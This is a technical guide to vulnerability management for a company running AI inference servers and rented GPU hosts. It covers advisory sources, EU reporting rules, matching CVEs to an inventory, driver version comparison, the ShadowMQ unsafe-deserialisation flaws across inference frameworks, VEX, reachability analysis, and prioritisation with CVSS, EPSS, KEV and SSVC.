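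The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. Its security agency, ENISA, runs the database and gives entries European identifiers alongside their CVE numbers. On 3 December 2026, ENISA also became the third organisation at the top level of the CVE Program, next to CISA and MITRE. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*, ENISA will recruit, train and oversee European numbering authorities. This spreads the work, but the European database is still closely tied to the CVE list. The example company gains little from reading both every day, but its tools should also accept identifiers that don't begin with "CVE", in case the CVE list ever stops.

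### Sources specific to the AI stack

Project advisories are usually the earliest notice of flaws in frameworks and gateways. Their main gap is that they miss fixes nobody labels as security fixes, as happened with Ollama in February 2026. The company should therefore follow every SGLang and LiteLLM release, including those without an advisory. Advisories also tend to cover only their own project's code. A flaw in Starlette appears under Starlette, and the SBOM shows that SGLang uses it.

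NVIDIA publishes its bulletins on its website and in a GitHub repository, where they are also available in CSAF, a standard machine-readable format. The repository keeps earlier versions of each file, so a script that compares versions can catch changes made after publication, such as NVIDIA's May 2026 correction of the driver versions in a bulletin. Anyone tracking these flaws should also follow new driver releases, because the fixed drivers came out about three weeks before the May and September bulletins.

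Neither NVIDIA nor GitHub covers the management controller. Its fixes come from the server maker, often well after AMI's notice, so the company needs notices from both AMI and the server maker.

The large cloud providers publish bulletins for flaws in their services, usually with a note on whether customers have to do anything. The example company can ignore these bulletins because it owns all its servers, including the 50 it rents out to customers. A company that rents GPU machines from a cloud provider should follow that provider's bulletins as well as NVIDIA's, because the provider may update the host but leave the customer to update the driver inside the virtual machine.

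CERT/CC publishes vulnerability notes on a small share of flaws, often ones that affect several vendors or whose vendor has not responded. By default it publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Its note on LeftoverLocals, a flaw that exposed data left in GPU memory, gathered the positions of different GPU makers, some of whose products were not affected.

Research papers are sometimes the only source for hardware flaws. GPUThor, a GPU memory flaw, has no CVE identifier, so no scanner can report it. Papers rarely list affected products as completely as advisories do, and nobody updates them when a vendor changes a default setting. Someone has to read the papers and check the tested cards against the company's inventory.

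### Reports that operators do not see

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that the duty applies only where there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. The lack of a fix doesn't by itself make a flaw reportable. The time limit for reporting starts when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after a quick initial assessment, that an attack has taken place.

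| Deadline | What the manufacturer files |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A fuller notification with an initial assessment |
| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | A final report |

The reports go through a single website that ENISA runs. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer chooses a national incident response team based on where its main EU establishment is, and that team passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. ENISA gets a copy at the same time, unless the manufacturer invokes an exception for special circumstances, in which case ENISA gets only part of the report at first.

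Operators do not receive these reports. The law separately requires manufacturers to inform affected users but sets no limit in hours, so an operator may learn of an attack well after the authorities do. The reports are secret because a public report on an unfixed flaw would also help other attackers.

The duty covers NVIDIA's drivers and the server makers' firmware if they are sold in the EU, because they are commercial products. It does not cover free open-source software that nobody monetises, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). SGLang is therefore probably exempt, while LiteLLM is more likely to be covered because it also has a paid edition. Organisations that support open-source projects will have a limited reporting duty from 11 December 2027.

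The example company's chat service is probably outside the law as well, because users reach it over the network and don't install it. If the company sold a phone app that couldn't work without the service, the service could count as part of that product, and the company would have to file reports itself.

### The sources compared, and a minimum list

| Source | Content | Delay | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
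| Project advisory | Cause, affected versions, fix | Often none | Unlabelled fixes; flaws in other projects' code |
| NVIDIA bulletin | Flaws and fixed versions for each driver branch | About three weeks after the fixed driver in May and September 2026 | First version may contain errors |
| CVE list | Identifier, description, references | Up to 72 hours after disclosure under the rules; weeks or months if the identifier comes late | Often no machine-readable product name |
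| NVD | CVE record, with added analysis for some | Usually an hour for the copy; no general deadline for the analysis | Analysis of most inference frameworks |
| GitHub Advisory Database | Package names and version ranges | Four days for CVE-2026-42208 | Drivers, firmware, hosted services |
| OSV | Entries from GitHub, Python and Linux distributions in one format | Follows its sources | Most firmware and commercial software |
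| Cloud bulletin | Effect on the provider's services and customers | Provider decides | Minor flaws that the provider fixes itself |
| CERT/CC note | Position of each vendor | 45 days after the report by default | Most flaws |
| Research paper | How a flaw works and which hardware the researchers tested | Often months after the report to the vendor | Fixed versions, later corrections |
| EU exploitation report | Attacks on a manufacturer's product | 24 hours for the first warning | Operators don't receive it |

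The example company can cover its fleet with a short list of subscriptions. Each one needs a named reader and a deputy. The urgent ones also need someone on call at weekends. For example, the GitHub entry for CVE-2026-42208 appeared on a Friday afternoon.

- All releases and advisories from SGLang and LiteLLM, with alerts to the person on call.
- Hourly OSV queries for every package in the stored SBOMs, which also cover Starlette and PyTorch.
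- NVIDIA's bulletins, including later changes to them, and its releases of drivers and the Container Toolkit.
- The Linux distributor's security notices for the kernel and container runtime.
- Firmware notices from the server maker and AMI.
- Additions to the KEV catalogue, which show that attacks have begun.
- vLLM's advisories, as a prompt to check SGLang for the same mistake.
- A monthly search of CERT/CC's notes and new research on GPU memory, mainly for the RTX A6000 cards in the hosts that the company rents out.

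## Matching announcements to the inventory

For each announced flaw, the example company needs a list of the hosts that have it. Several hundred new CVE records appear each day, so a program has to do most of this matching. It can waste engineers' time with false alarms, and it can miss a match and leave a host exposed without anyone knowing.

### The procedure

The program takes one announcement and one host's inventory record at a time.

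1. Identify the product. The program looks for the announced product among the host's components, including those in the SBOMs of its container images.
2. Compare the version. If the product is there, the program checks whether the installed version falls within an affected range.
3. Check the configuration. Some flaws need a particular setting, operating system or GPU model.
4. Record the result as affected, not affected, fixed or unknown, with the date, the reason and the version of the advisory.

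The SBOM for chat-017, the host with the old SGLang image, lists Starlette 0.52.1. CVE-2026-48710, the flaw in how Starlette assembles addresses, affects versions before 1.0.1. The flaw matters only if SGLang has an access check that uses the assembled address. Nobody at the company knows whether it does, so the program records "affected", and the team replaces the image.

Matching tools need to report "unknown" as a separate result. Many show only the flaws they found, so a component they couldn't identify looks the same as a safe one.

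The company should match each new announcement to the inventory as it arrives and repeat the whole comparison every night. A result can change when someone installs another version or when the vendor corrects the advisory, as NVIDIA did in May.

The configuration check is the hardest to automate. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190*, the version field for GeForce cards on one Windows branch contains the range "prior to 582.53" and a note that only Maxwell, Volta and Pascal GPUs are affected. A program that reads only the number would raise a false alarm for every newer card. It is safer to have a person review any record with extra words in the version field.

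### CPE names and package URLs

Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) is the naming scheme that the NVD uses. A CPE name for NVIDIA's Linux driver looks like this:

`cpe:2.3:a:nvidia:gpu_display_driver:580.126.09:*:*:*:*:linux:*:*`

The "a" stands for application, and the vendor, product and version follow. An asterisk means "any". The scheme can describe almost anything, including drivers and firmware, but someone has to attach the right name to each record.

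NVIDIA's record for CVE-2026-24187, the use-after-free flaw in the Linux driver, has no CPE name, as MITRE's copy shows. Until someone else adds one, a scanner that finds flaws only by CPE name will miss this one without reporting an error, so a vulnerable host looks clean. The record also gives the affected versions in prose, such as "All driver versions prior to 580.159.03", in a field where a program would expect a number.

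Other databases try to fill these gaps. For CVE-2026-24196, another of the May flaws, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24196* shows NVIDIA's prose beside a machine-readable range for `gpu_display_driver`, probably taken from the NVD. GCVE (2025) marks the CPE name for an older driver flaw, CVE-2025-23277, as "guessed", and a wrong guess can attach a flaw to the wrong product. The same record gives the affected version only as "R575", the name of a driver branch, so a program cannot tell which R575 releases are safe.

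Package URLs, which SBOMs use, avoid much of this trouble because the name comes from the package registry itself. The Starlette on chat-017 is `pkg:pypi/starlette@0.52.1`, and OSV can look up exactly that. The scheme fails in other places:

- The GPU driver often comes from NVIDIA's installer and the management controller's firmware from the server maker, so neither has a registry name that advisories use.
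- A Linux distribution's Starlette package has a different package URL from the one on PyPI, so an advisory for one may not match the other.
- If the company builds its own modified SGLang and gives it a new name, SGLang's advisories no longer match it.
- A library copied into another package has no package URL of its own unless the SBOM lists it separately.

The company can identify packages from a registry by their package URLs and keep a short table by hand for everything else. Each row links a name in the inventory, such as "GPU driver, H100", to the name in the vendor's bulletin, in this case "Tesla, Linux".

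### Comparing driver versions

Suppose one of the company's H100 hosts still runs driver 580.126.09. It is vulnerable to CVE-2026-24187, because the first fixed version in its branch, R580, is 580.159.03. NVIDIA also fixed the vulnerability in two other branches, and the lowest fixed version is 535.309.01, which applies only to R535. A program that compares the host's driver with that version would wrongly report the host as safe, because 580 is greater than 535.

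The program should find the branch from the first part of the version number and compare only within that branch. It should compare the parts as whole numbers, because in a text comparison 580.65.06 seems newer than 580.159.03, as the character 6 comes after 1.

The operator who asked NVIDIA's forum about servers on a closed network, in *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, also listed 11 machines and asked which of them needed an update. Applying the ranges in NVIDIA's record gives these results:

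| Servers | Installed driver | First fixed version in the branch | Result for CVE-2026-24187 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (A100, L40S, H100) | 580.173.02 | 580.159.03 | Fixed |
| 3 (L4) | 580.65.06 | 580.159.03 | Affected |
| 3 (A100) | 535.261.03 | 535.309.01 | Affected |
| 1 (L40S) | 535.129.03 | 535.309.01 | Affected |
| 1 (H100 NVL) | 575.57.08 | None listed | Unknown |

Comparing every server with 535.309.01 would have wrongly marked the three with L4 cards and the one on R575 as patched. Using the highest fixed version, 595.71.05, would have wrongly flagged the three servers that already had the fix.

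The R575 server is the hardest to judge. NVIDIA's record sets the default status to "unaffected", so a program that follows the record literally would treat any branch it doesn't mention as safe. As with R570, NVIDIA more likely left the branch out because it no longer releases fixes for it. The operator should treat the server as vulnerable and move it to a supported branch.

The choice of source also matters. The wrong R580 version in ASCII.jp's table is the one on the H100 host, so a program that used that table could have cleared that host. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists "580.159.03 or lower" as affected but also gives 580.159.03 as the patched version, so a program that used its affected range would keep raising alarms for updated hosts. OSG tells administrators to install the fixed releases "listed above", but its notice names only the branches.

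Release notes also don't reliably show which vulnerabilities a driver fixes. The fixed issues listed in the notes for NVIDIA driver 580.159.03, released on 28 April, include a black screen and a debugger crash but no CVE (NVIDIA, 2026). The company should therefore take the ranges of affected driver versions from NVIDIA's bulletin, preferably the machine-readable version, and check them against the CVE record.

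Each result also applies to only one bulletin. The company's other chat hosts, which run version 580.159.03, count as fixed for May's flaws but not for September's.

### Fixes that keep the old version number

Linux distributions often take a fix from a newer release and add it to the older version that their customers already run. This practice, called backporting, spares customers the other changes in the newer release. It also makes simple version comparisons unreliable, because the software's original version number stays the same.

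The kernel on chat-017 is 6.8.0-124. The 6.8 comes from the Linux kernel project, which stopped maintaining that series in 2024, and the 124 is Ubuntu's build number. A scanner that compares 6.8 with the kernel project's fixed versions would report hundreds of flaws that Ubuntu has already fixed. People who see that list every day soon stop reading it and miss the few real flaws.

Ubuntu's security notice *USN-8748-1* (10 September 2026) covers flaws in more than a dozen parts of the kernel, but the corrected package is still called `linux-nvidia-6.17`. To know whether a host has the fixes, the program must compare the host's full package version with the one in the notice.

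The program should choose advisory data based on where each package came from. Packages from Ubuntu need Ubuntu's data, and packages from PyPI need OSV's or GitHub's. SUSE ships NVIDIA's driver under SUSE package names, such as `nvidia-open-driver-G06-signed`, and announces fixes under SUSE identifiers.

This works only if the distributor has assessed the flaw. Debian's entry for *CVE-2026-24190* contained a copy of the description and the note "check", with no status for any package. For such flaws the program should record "unknown" and fall back on NVIDIA's version ranges.

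Computer makers renumber drivers too. Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026), a notice for personal computers, lists 32.0.15.9608 as the fixed version for several of the May flaws. Windows stores NVIDIA's version in the last five digits, so this is driver 596.08, although NVIDIA's own bulletin lists 596.36 as the earliest fixed version. Dell may have received an earlier build that already had the fixes, but the version number alone isn't enough to confirm this.

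### ShadowMQ: one mistake in six projects

Matching depends on names, so it fails when developers copy code from one project into another. The copied code still has the flaw but is now under the second project's name, which the original project's advisory doesn't mention.

The security company Oligo found a large case of this in inference frameworks and named it ShadowMQ. According to Oligo's *ShadowMQ*, it began in 2024 with Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a library for exchanging messages between programs over a network. The library's `recv_pyobj` function unpickles whatever it receives, and a pickle can contain code that runs when it is unpickled. Llama Stack called this function on a connection that required no login, so anyone who could reach the connection could run code on the server.

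Oligo then found nearly the same pattern in five other projects. In SGLang, the vulnerable file begins with a comment that it is adapted from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is weaker for the rest. The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause, but Oligo documents no copying from Llama Stack into vLLM or TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference framework. Their developers may have chosen the same convenient function independently. Either way, an advisory for one project won't match the others in an operator's inventory.

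The six projects responded differently:

| Project | Identifier | What the developers did | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data | Fixed since October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a new engine the default and left the flaw in the old one | Old engine removed in version 0.11.0 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check that messages come from a trusted sender | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
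| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format | Fixed |
| SGLang | None in November 2025 | Made incomplete fixes | Related flaws announced in March 2026 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft, research software) | None | Nothing | Unpatched in November 2025 |

Oligo describes the vLLM flaw as fixed, while The Hacker News says it was not fixed but avoided by default. The second description is more useful for matching because, until the developers removed the old engine, whether a host was vulnerable depended on the engine its operator had selected as well as the vLLM version. The protection from NVIDIA's fix also depends on attackers not having the secret key behind the connection's check.

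The SGLang row applies to the example company. In November 2025, a scanner would not have found the problem because the problem had no CVE identifier, even though SGLang's maintainers had acknowledged Oligo's analysis. In March 2026, CERT/CC published a note on CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, which cover two more places where SGLang unpickled data from ZeroMQ connections without requiring a login. Both are in optional features, one for generating images and video and the other for spreading parts of the work over several servers. The company should check whether its hosts use either feature.

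The operator should also check where SGLang's ZeroMQ connections accept traffic. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of them clearly on production inference servers. The inventory already lists each host's open ports, so this check works even for a flaw that nobody has named.

### Searching for the same mistake elsewhere

A researcher found ShadowMQ by noticing a pattern and looking for it by hand. Dong and colleagues studied whether such repetition is common and whether software can find it.

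A study of 688 GitHub repositories of AI infrastructure looked more closely at seven frameworks for training models and found that their features overlap. Of eight common features, such as support for vLLM or for resuming an interrupted run, five appeared in six of the seven frameworks. The count relied on file and folder names, so it shows that the frameworks do similar jobs, but not that their code behaves identically.

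Of the 251 published flaws in their count, 232 had a public explanation of how they worked. The largest group shared across projects was flaws that let requests exhaust a server's resources, with 16 in four projects. Bypassed access checks followed, with 13 flaws in four projects. The flaws in fetching addresses and loading model files, described in earlier sections, were fewer but spread over more projects.

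Their search tool, InfraScope, is the system of AI agents mentioned in the first section. The agents describe how outside input reaches a dangerous operation in the known flaw and which check is missing. They then sort another project's files by function and first search those that do the same job as the flawed code. They try to confirm each candidate by running a test in an isolated container.

A typical find involved LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two tools for further training existing models. In LLaMA-Factory (CVE-2025-53002), a user could enter the location of an adapter, a small add-on to a model, and the program would load it unsafely. ms-swift had the same flaw, but its web interface starts a separate command to do the loading. The code looks different in the two tools, so a search for copied text would miss the shared flaw.

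The main test used eight known flaws and 20 repositories. Dong and colleagues ran two other tools on the same task: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and Vulnhalla, which combines a conventional code scanner with a language model. They checked every result by hand.

| Tool | Reported | Real | False | Missed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 31 | 24 | 7 | 45 | 52 million |
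| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39 | 44 | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 16 | 59 | 15 million |

InfraScope found almost as many real flaws as Claude Code with far fewer false reports, which matters to a small team because someone has to check each report. Seven of the eight known flaws led to at least one find.

The table probably overstates how well all three tools did, however. Dong and colleagues built their list of 69 real flaws from candidates that the tools reported, so it probably leaves out flaws that no tool found. InfraScope found 24 of the 69, about 35%, but its share of all the real flaws in the 20 repositories may be lower. It isn't fully clear how the researchers reached 69, because the three tools' real finds in the table add up to at most 59. InfraScope missed many flaws because it was limited to three rounds of inspection per repository. In GPT-SoVITS, a speech program,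 it reported the missing flaws after the eighth round, at about three times the cost.

The test also left out the two largest shared groups, exhausted resources and bypassed access checks, and its 20 repositories did not include vLLM, SGLang or LiteLLM. Dong and colleagues chose popular projects with close counterparts, which favours this kind of search. On the other hand, they used DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, and stronger models have come out since.

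Any flaw such a tool reports is worth having an engineer at the example company check, but a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the code is safe. When vLLM announces a serious flaw, the company can have an agent examine the part of SGLang that does the same job. If the agent finds the flaw there, the company should report it privately to SGLang's maintainers.

### VEX: "present but not affected"

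Matching by name and version also produces many alarms about flaws that can't harm the product. A program may include a flawed library but never use the flawed part. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement records this in a form that scanners can read. It gives one product's status for one flaw as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation.

A "not affected" statement should give a reason, and the standard list has five:

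- The product doesn't contain the component.
- The product contains the component but not the vulnerable code.
- The vulnerable code never runs.
- An attacker cannot control the vulnerable code.
- The product already has a protection that prevents the attack.

SGLang's maintainers could, for example, issue a statement that SGLang has no access check of the kind the Starlette flaw defeats. Every operator could then dismiss that alert without studying SGLang's code. Red Hat publishes such statements for its products in VEX files, which scanners such as Trivy can read.

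There are few good measurements of how many false alarms VEX removes. VEX can remove an alarm only if somebody has written a statement for that exact product and the scanner reads it correctly. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova and Ekstedt (2025) ran several scanners that support VEX on the same container images and found little agreement among the results. They could not fully explain the differences.

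A vendor's statement that its product is unaffected can also be wrong, because the vendor has an interest in making that claim and can't know every customer's configuration. For example, the vLLM flaw in the old engine was harmless to most operators, but it did affect those who had switched that engine on.

The company can conveniently store the results of the fourth step by writing VEX statements for its own images. It should tie each statement to an image digest and include the reason for it. A new image then starts without the old exemptions, and somebody checks whether each reason still holds.

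### Checking whether the vulnerable code can run

Reachability analysis looks for evidence that the vulnerable code can run. One method traces which functions call which others, without running the program. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, the study that ran Syft and Trivy on lock files from Python projects, also found that 97.5% of the scanners' alarms were false, mostly because the projects never called the vulnerable code. Tracing function calls removed 63.3% of these false alarms.

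That is a large reduction, but it starts from a very high level. Out of 1,000 alarms, 975 would be false and 25 real. Tracing would remove 617 of the false ones and leave 358. Even if it kept every real alarm, about 93% of the remaining alarms would be false.

Tracing can also wrongly rule out a real vulnerability. In ms-swift, the path from the web form to the unsafe loading passes through a separate command, and Dong and colleagues point out that a search for direct function calls would lose the path there. A similar gap is plausible in the company's own service, because SGLang starts its scheduler as a separate process and passes messages to it. Python programs can also choose which function to call while running, which makes a complete trace difficult.

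The other method monitors the running program. Oligo, which sells such a tool, says the tool detects when `recv_pyobj` runs and passes data to pickle. This avoids guessing about calls, but it shows only what ran during monitoring. A video decoder would look unreachable if no customer had sent a video in that time.

Successfully running code does not always reveal a security problem either. Most of InfraScope's seven false reports concerned code it had successfully run. One was about a notebook program meant to run the user's code, so running it gave the user no new rights. Someone still has to determine who can supply the input and whether that person should be able to do what the code allows.

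On the chat hosts, the company can use reachability analysis to sort alarms about Python packages, since it controls the programs that use them. The analysis helps little with the driver on the 50 rented hosts, where customers write their own programs and can call any driver function open to them. The company has to assume that these customers can reach the vulnerable code.

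## Deciding what to fix first

The example company has more affected hosts than it can update at once, because every driver update takes a host out of service for a while. Many teams work through such a backlog in order of severity score. Suppose the company's list on 4 December 2026 starts like this:

| Flaw | Score | Situation in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-47574, NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager | 9.9 | The company doesn't use this software |
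| CVE-2026-5760, SGLang | 9.8 | An attack needs a malicious model file, and the hosts load only approved models |
| CVE-2026-59822, LiteLLM | 8.8 | Attackers have exploited it elsewhere, and the gateway faces the internet |
| CVE-2026-24190, NVIDIA driver | 7.8 | The 50 rented hosts run it, and strangers run programs on them |

The scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting these flaws or how the company uses the products. Other signals supply some of this information, but each is also incomplete.

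### CVSS: how severe the flaw is

Someone who scores a flaw under CVSS 3.1 answers eight questions about it and records the answers in a short code called a vector. CERT.hr (2026), Croatia's computer emergency response team, gives the vector of CVE-2026-24190, and the table below explains its eight parts. The standard assigns a weight to each answer except the scope:

| Code | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
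| AV:L | The attacker needs local access | 0.55 |
| AC:L | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| PR:L | The attacker needs an ordinary user's rights | 0.62 (0.68 if the scope is changed) |
| UI:N | Nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| S:U | The damage stays within one security boundary | Selects the formula |
| C:H, I:H, A:H | Complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | 0.56 each |

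Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, print the formulas for both values of the scope. With these weights, they give:

| Step | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Combined loss | 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148 | 0.9148 |
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873 | 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.835 | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.012 |
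| Total | 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708 | 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.012) = 8.705 |
| Score, after rounding up | 7.8 | 8.8 |

Changing a single answer adds a full point to the CVSS score, and people often disagree on that answer. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users who scored the same flaw differently from one another. Some also changed their own scores over time. The inconsistencies arose largely because terms such as scope are ambiguously defined.

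The attack vector matters as much. If attackers could exploit the driver flaw over a network, it would score 8.8 with the scope unchanged and 9.9 with the scope changed. Two of the eight answers therefore make the difference between the bottom and the top of the company's list.

CVSS lets operators replace the published metric values with ones that fit their own systems. On a rented host, a customer who exploits the driver can break out of the container and reach other customers, so the company can justify changing the scope metric and scoring the flaw 8.8. It should leave the attack vector unchanged, because CVSS also counts a remote login as local access.

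CVSS also distinguishes poorly among serious flaws. Any flaw that lets a stranger take full control of a system over a network, without a login or any special conditions, scores at least 9.8. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) examined 38,368 flaws published in the NVD between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and found that 3,743 of them, almost one in ten, scored exactly 9.8.

CVSS 4, released in November 2023, replaces the scope question with separate ratings for damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems. Scorers also state whether an attack depends on particular conditions in the target. Scores come from a lookup table of ranked groups instead of a formula, so nobody can work them out by hand as above. Scorers can also record whether attacks or exploit code are known. Leaving this blank has the same effect on the score as reporting attacks, so an answer can only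 lower it.

CVSS 3 and CVSS 4 scores aren't directly comparable. LiteLLM's 8.8 is a CVSS 4 score, and the same flaw scores 8.2 under version 3. The company's list keeps the same order either way, but mixing versions in a longer list could change the order.

### EPSS: how likely an attack is

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, publishes new estimates every day. According to Hellsten and colleagues, the model learns from past attacks. Its inputs include the CVE record and its references, signs that exploit code exists, and attacks that network sensors and decoy servers have recorded. FIRST switched to version 5 on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement over version 4, but the company's team helped create EPSS.

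A flaw with a 2% chance of exploitation every month has a 21.5% chance of being exploited within a year, because the chance that nobody exploits it for 12 months is 0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times, or 78.5%. Hellsten and colleagues make the same conversion using days, which gives 21.8%, and call the assumption of a constant score naive. An earlier study they cite found that an average of 677 flaws a day changed their EPSS score, and that increases were more than three times as common as decreases.

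The same arithmetic applies to a backlog. If the company has 50 flaws, each with a 2% chance of being exploited within a month, and the attacks are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is about 64%. That figure includes attacks on anyone, so it does not measure the company's own risk.

NIST's Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) measure, published in May 2025, uses past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that attackers have already exploited a flaw. It splits the time since the first score into 30-day windows, takes the score from the start of each, and combines these scores as above. If a flaw's scores for three complete windows were 2%, 10% and 40%, LEV is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60), or about 47%. LEV scales the score for an unfinished window by the fraction of its 30 days that have passed.

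LEV is useful when a flaw's EPSS score has fallen, because attackers may have exploited the flaw while the score was high. NIST describes the LEV value as a lower bound but doesn't know its margin of error. It suggests using 100% for any flaw in the KEV catalogue, and the higher of the EPSS score and the LEV value for all others.

### What EPSS can know about AI frameworks

The EPSS model depends on recorded attacks. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of about 12,000 flaws exploited each month, which is a lot of data for common software. Attacks on rarer software, such as SGLang, are harder to record. A network sensor usually needs a rule that recognises an attack on SGLang, and a decoy server attracts such attacks only if it looks like SGLang. A low score may therefore mean that attackers aren't interested, or that nobody is watching for their attacks.

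New flaws are harder to prioritise because their EPSS scores can be low or missing at first. CVE-2025-68613 is a flaw in n8n, a workflow tool often used in AI systems. Martinuz and Ceravolo found that its EPSS score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% after 30 days. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 11 March 2026, so the later score was a useful warning, but someone who checked only in the first week could have dismissed the flaw. A study of Microsoft flaws, cited by Hellsten and colleagues, found that more than 22% of later-exploited flaws had no EPSS score before exploitation, and only 19.9% ever scored above 50%.

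Flaws without a published CVE record are missing. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 identifiers that appeared in public advisories or elsewhere but had no record in the CVE list.

The example company should move an SGLang or LiteLLM flaw up the list if its EPSS score is high or rising, but shouldn't move it down if the score is low. For the Linux kernel, which many organisations watch, a low score is better evidence that a flaw is unlikely to be exploited.

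### KEV: attacks that have already happened

CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and operators have a clear remedy. An entry is strong evidence because it is based on actual exploitation rather than a forecast. But somebody has to suffer an attack, notice it and report it before CISA can list the flaw, and the date of the entry doesn't show when the attacks began.

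The delay between a flaw's publication and its listing varies a lot. According to Martinuz and Ceravolo's counts, 132 of the flaws published between March and December 2025 entered CISA's catalogue within 210 days. CISA listed 70 of them (53%) within a week of publication and 92 (70%) within 30 days. The other 40 took longer, as did LiteLLM's CVE-2026-59822, which took eight weeks.

The catalogue is also far from complete. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 4,599 flaws on a list kept by the security company VulnCheck, which includes all of CISA's entries and adds exploitation evidence from other sources. A company that wants earlier or broader warnings can check both lists, but a flaw's absence from either doesn't mean it is safe.

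### SSVC: a decision instead of a score

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) with CISA in 2019. The method replaces a score with a few questions whose answers lead to a decision. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives an example tree for operators with four inputs:

- Exploitation: none known, public exploit code, or active attacks.
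- Exposure of the system: small, controlled or open.
- Whether attackers can reliably automate the attack.
- Human impact, which combines the danger to people with the harm to the organisation's work.

The four outcomes are "defer", "scheduled" (at the next regular maintenance), "out-of-cycle" (at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary) and "immediate" (stop normal operations if necessary). An outage of the example company's chat API wouldn't endanger anyone but would stop an essential part of its business, which counts as a medium impact. For that level, the tree gives:

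| Evidence of attacks | Automatable | Small exposure | Controlled | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Defer | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| None | Yes | Scheduled | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| Public exploit code | Yes or no | Scheduled | Scheduled | Scheduled |
| Active attacks | No | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Active attacks | Yes | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |

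An interim control can change an answer. For example, a firewall rule may reduce exposure from open to controlled, but CERT/CC warns that this lasts only until someone changes the rule.

The tree causes two problems for the example company. "Small" exposure includes any local program, so read literally it covers the driver flaw on the rented hosts, and the company would defer the fix. The company should answer "open", because anyone with a payment card can get onto those hosts. Also, at medium impact, only active attacks speed up the work, and the company may not get that warning before its gateway is attacked.

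The question about automation can also mislead operators, because they would miss most of the exploited flaws if they concentrated on automatable ones. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, analysed CISA's data on more than 154,000 flaws and found that 61% of the exploited ones can't be automated.

CISA uses its own decision tree for flaws that matter to US governments and critical infrastructure. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists the tree's outcomes as "track", a variant of "track" with closer monitoring, "attend" and "act". Under SSVC, each organisation makes such choices for itself, so the example company can write its own tree, provided that everyone on the team uses the same one.

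### How well the methods find exploited flaws

Martinuz and Ceravolo tested CVSS 3 and EPSS under a fixed time limit, which most teams face. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% by each method, and counted how many of those CISA added to the KEV catalogue in the next 180 days. They excluded flaws already in the catalogue by day 30.

| Flaws published | Selected by each method | Later in KEV | Found by CVSS | Found by EPSS | Found by neither |
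|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Picking flaws at random would have found about two of the 40 in 2025. Both methods did better, and EPSS did much better than CVSS. But EPSS still missed 24 of the 40, and fewer than one in 100 of the flaws it selected entered the catalogue.

Ties make the CVSS results partly arbitrary. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 CVSS places went to flaws that scored exactly 9.8, and the researchers chose among them by publication date, oldest first. Other ways of breaking the ties could have found between three and nine of the 40, still fewer than EPSS. In the 2026 group, they could have found between one and five of the 11, so the result there doesn't show which method is better.

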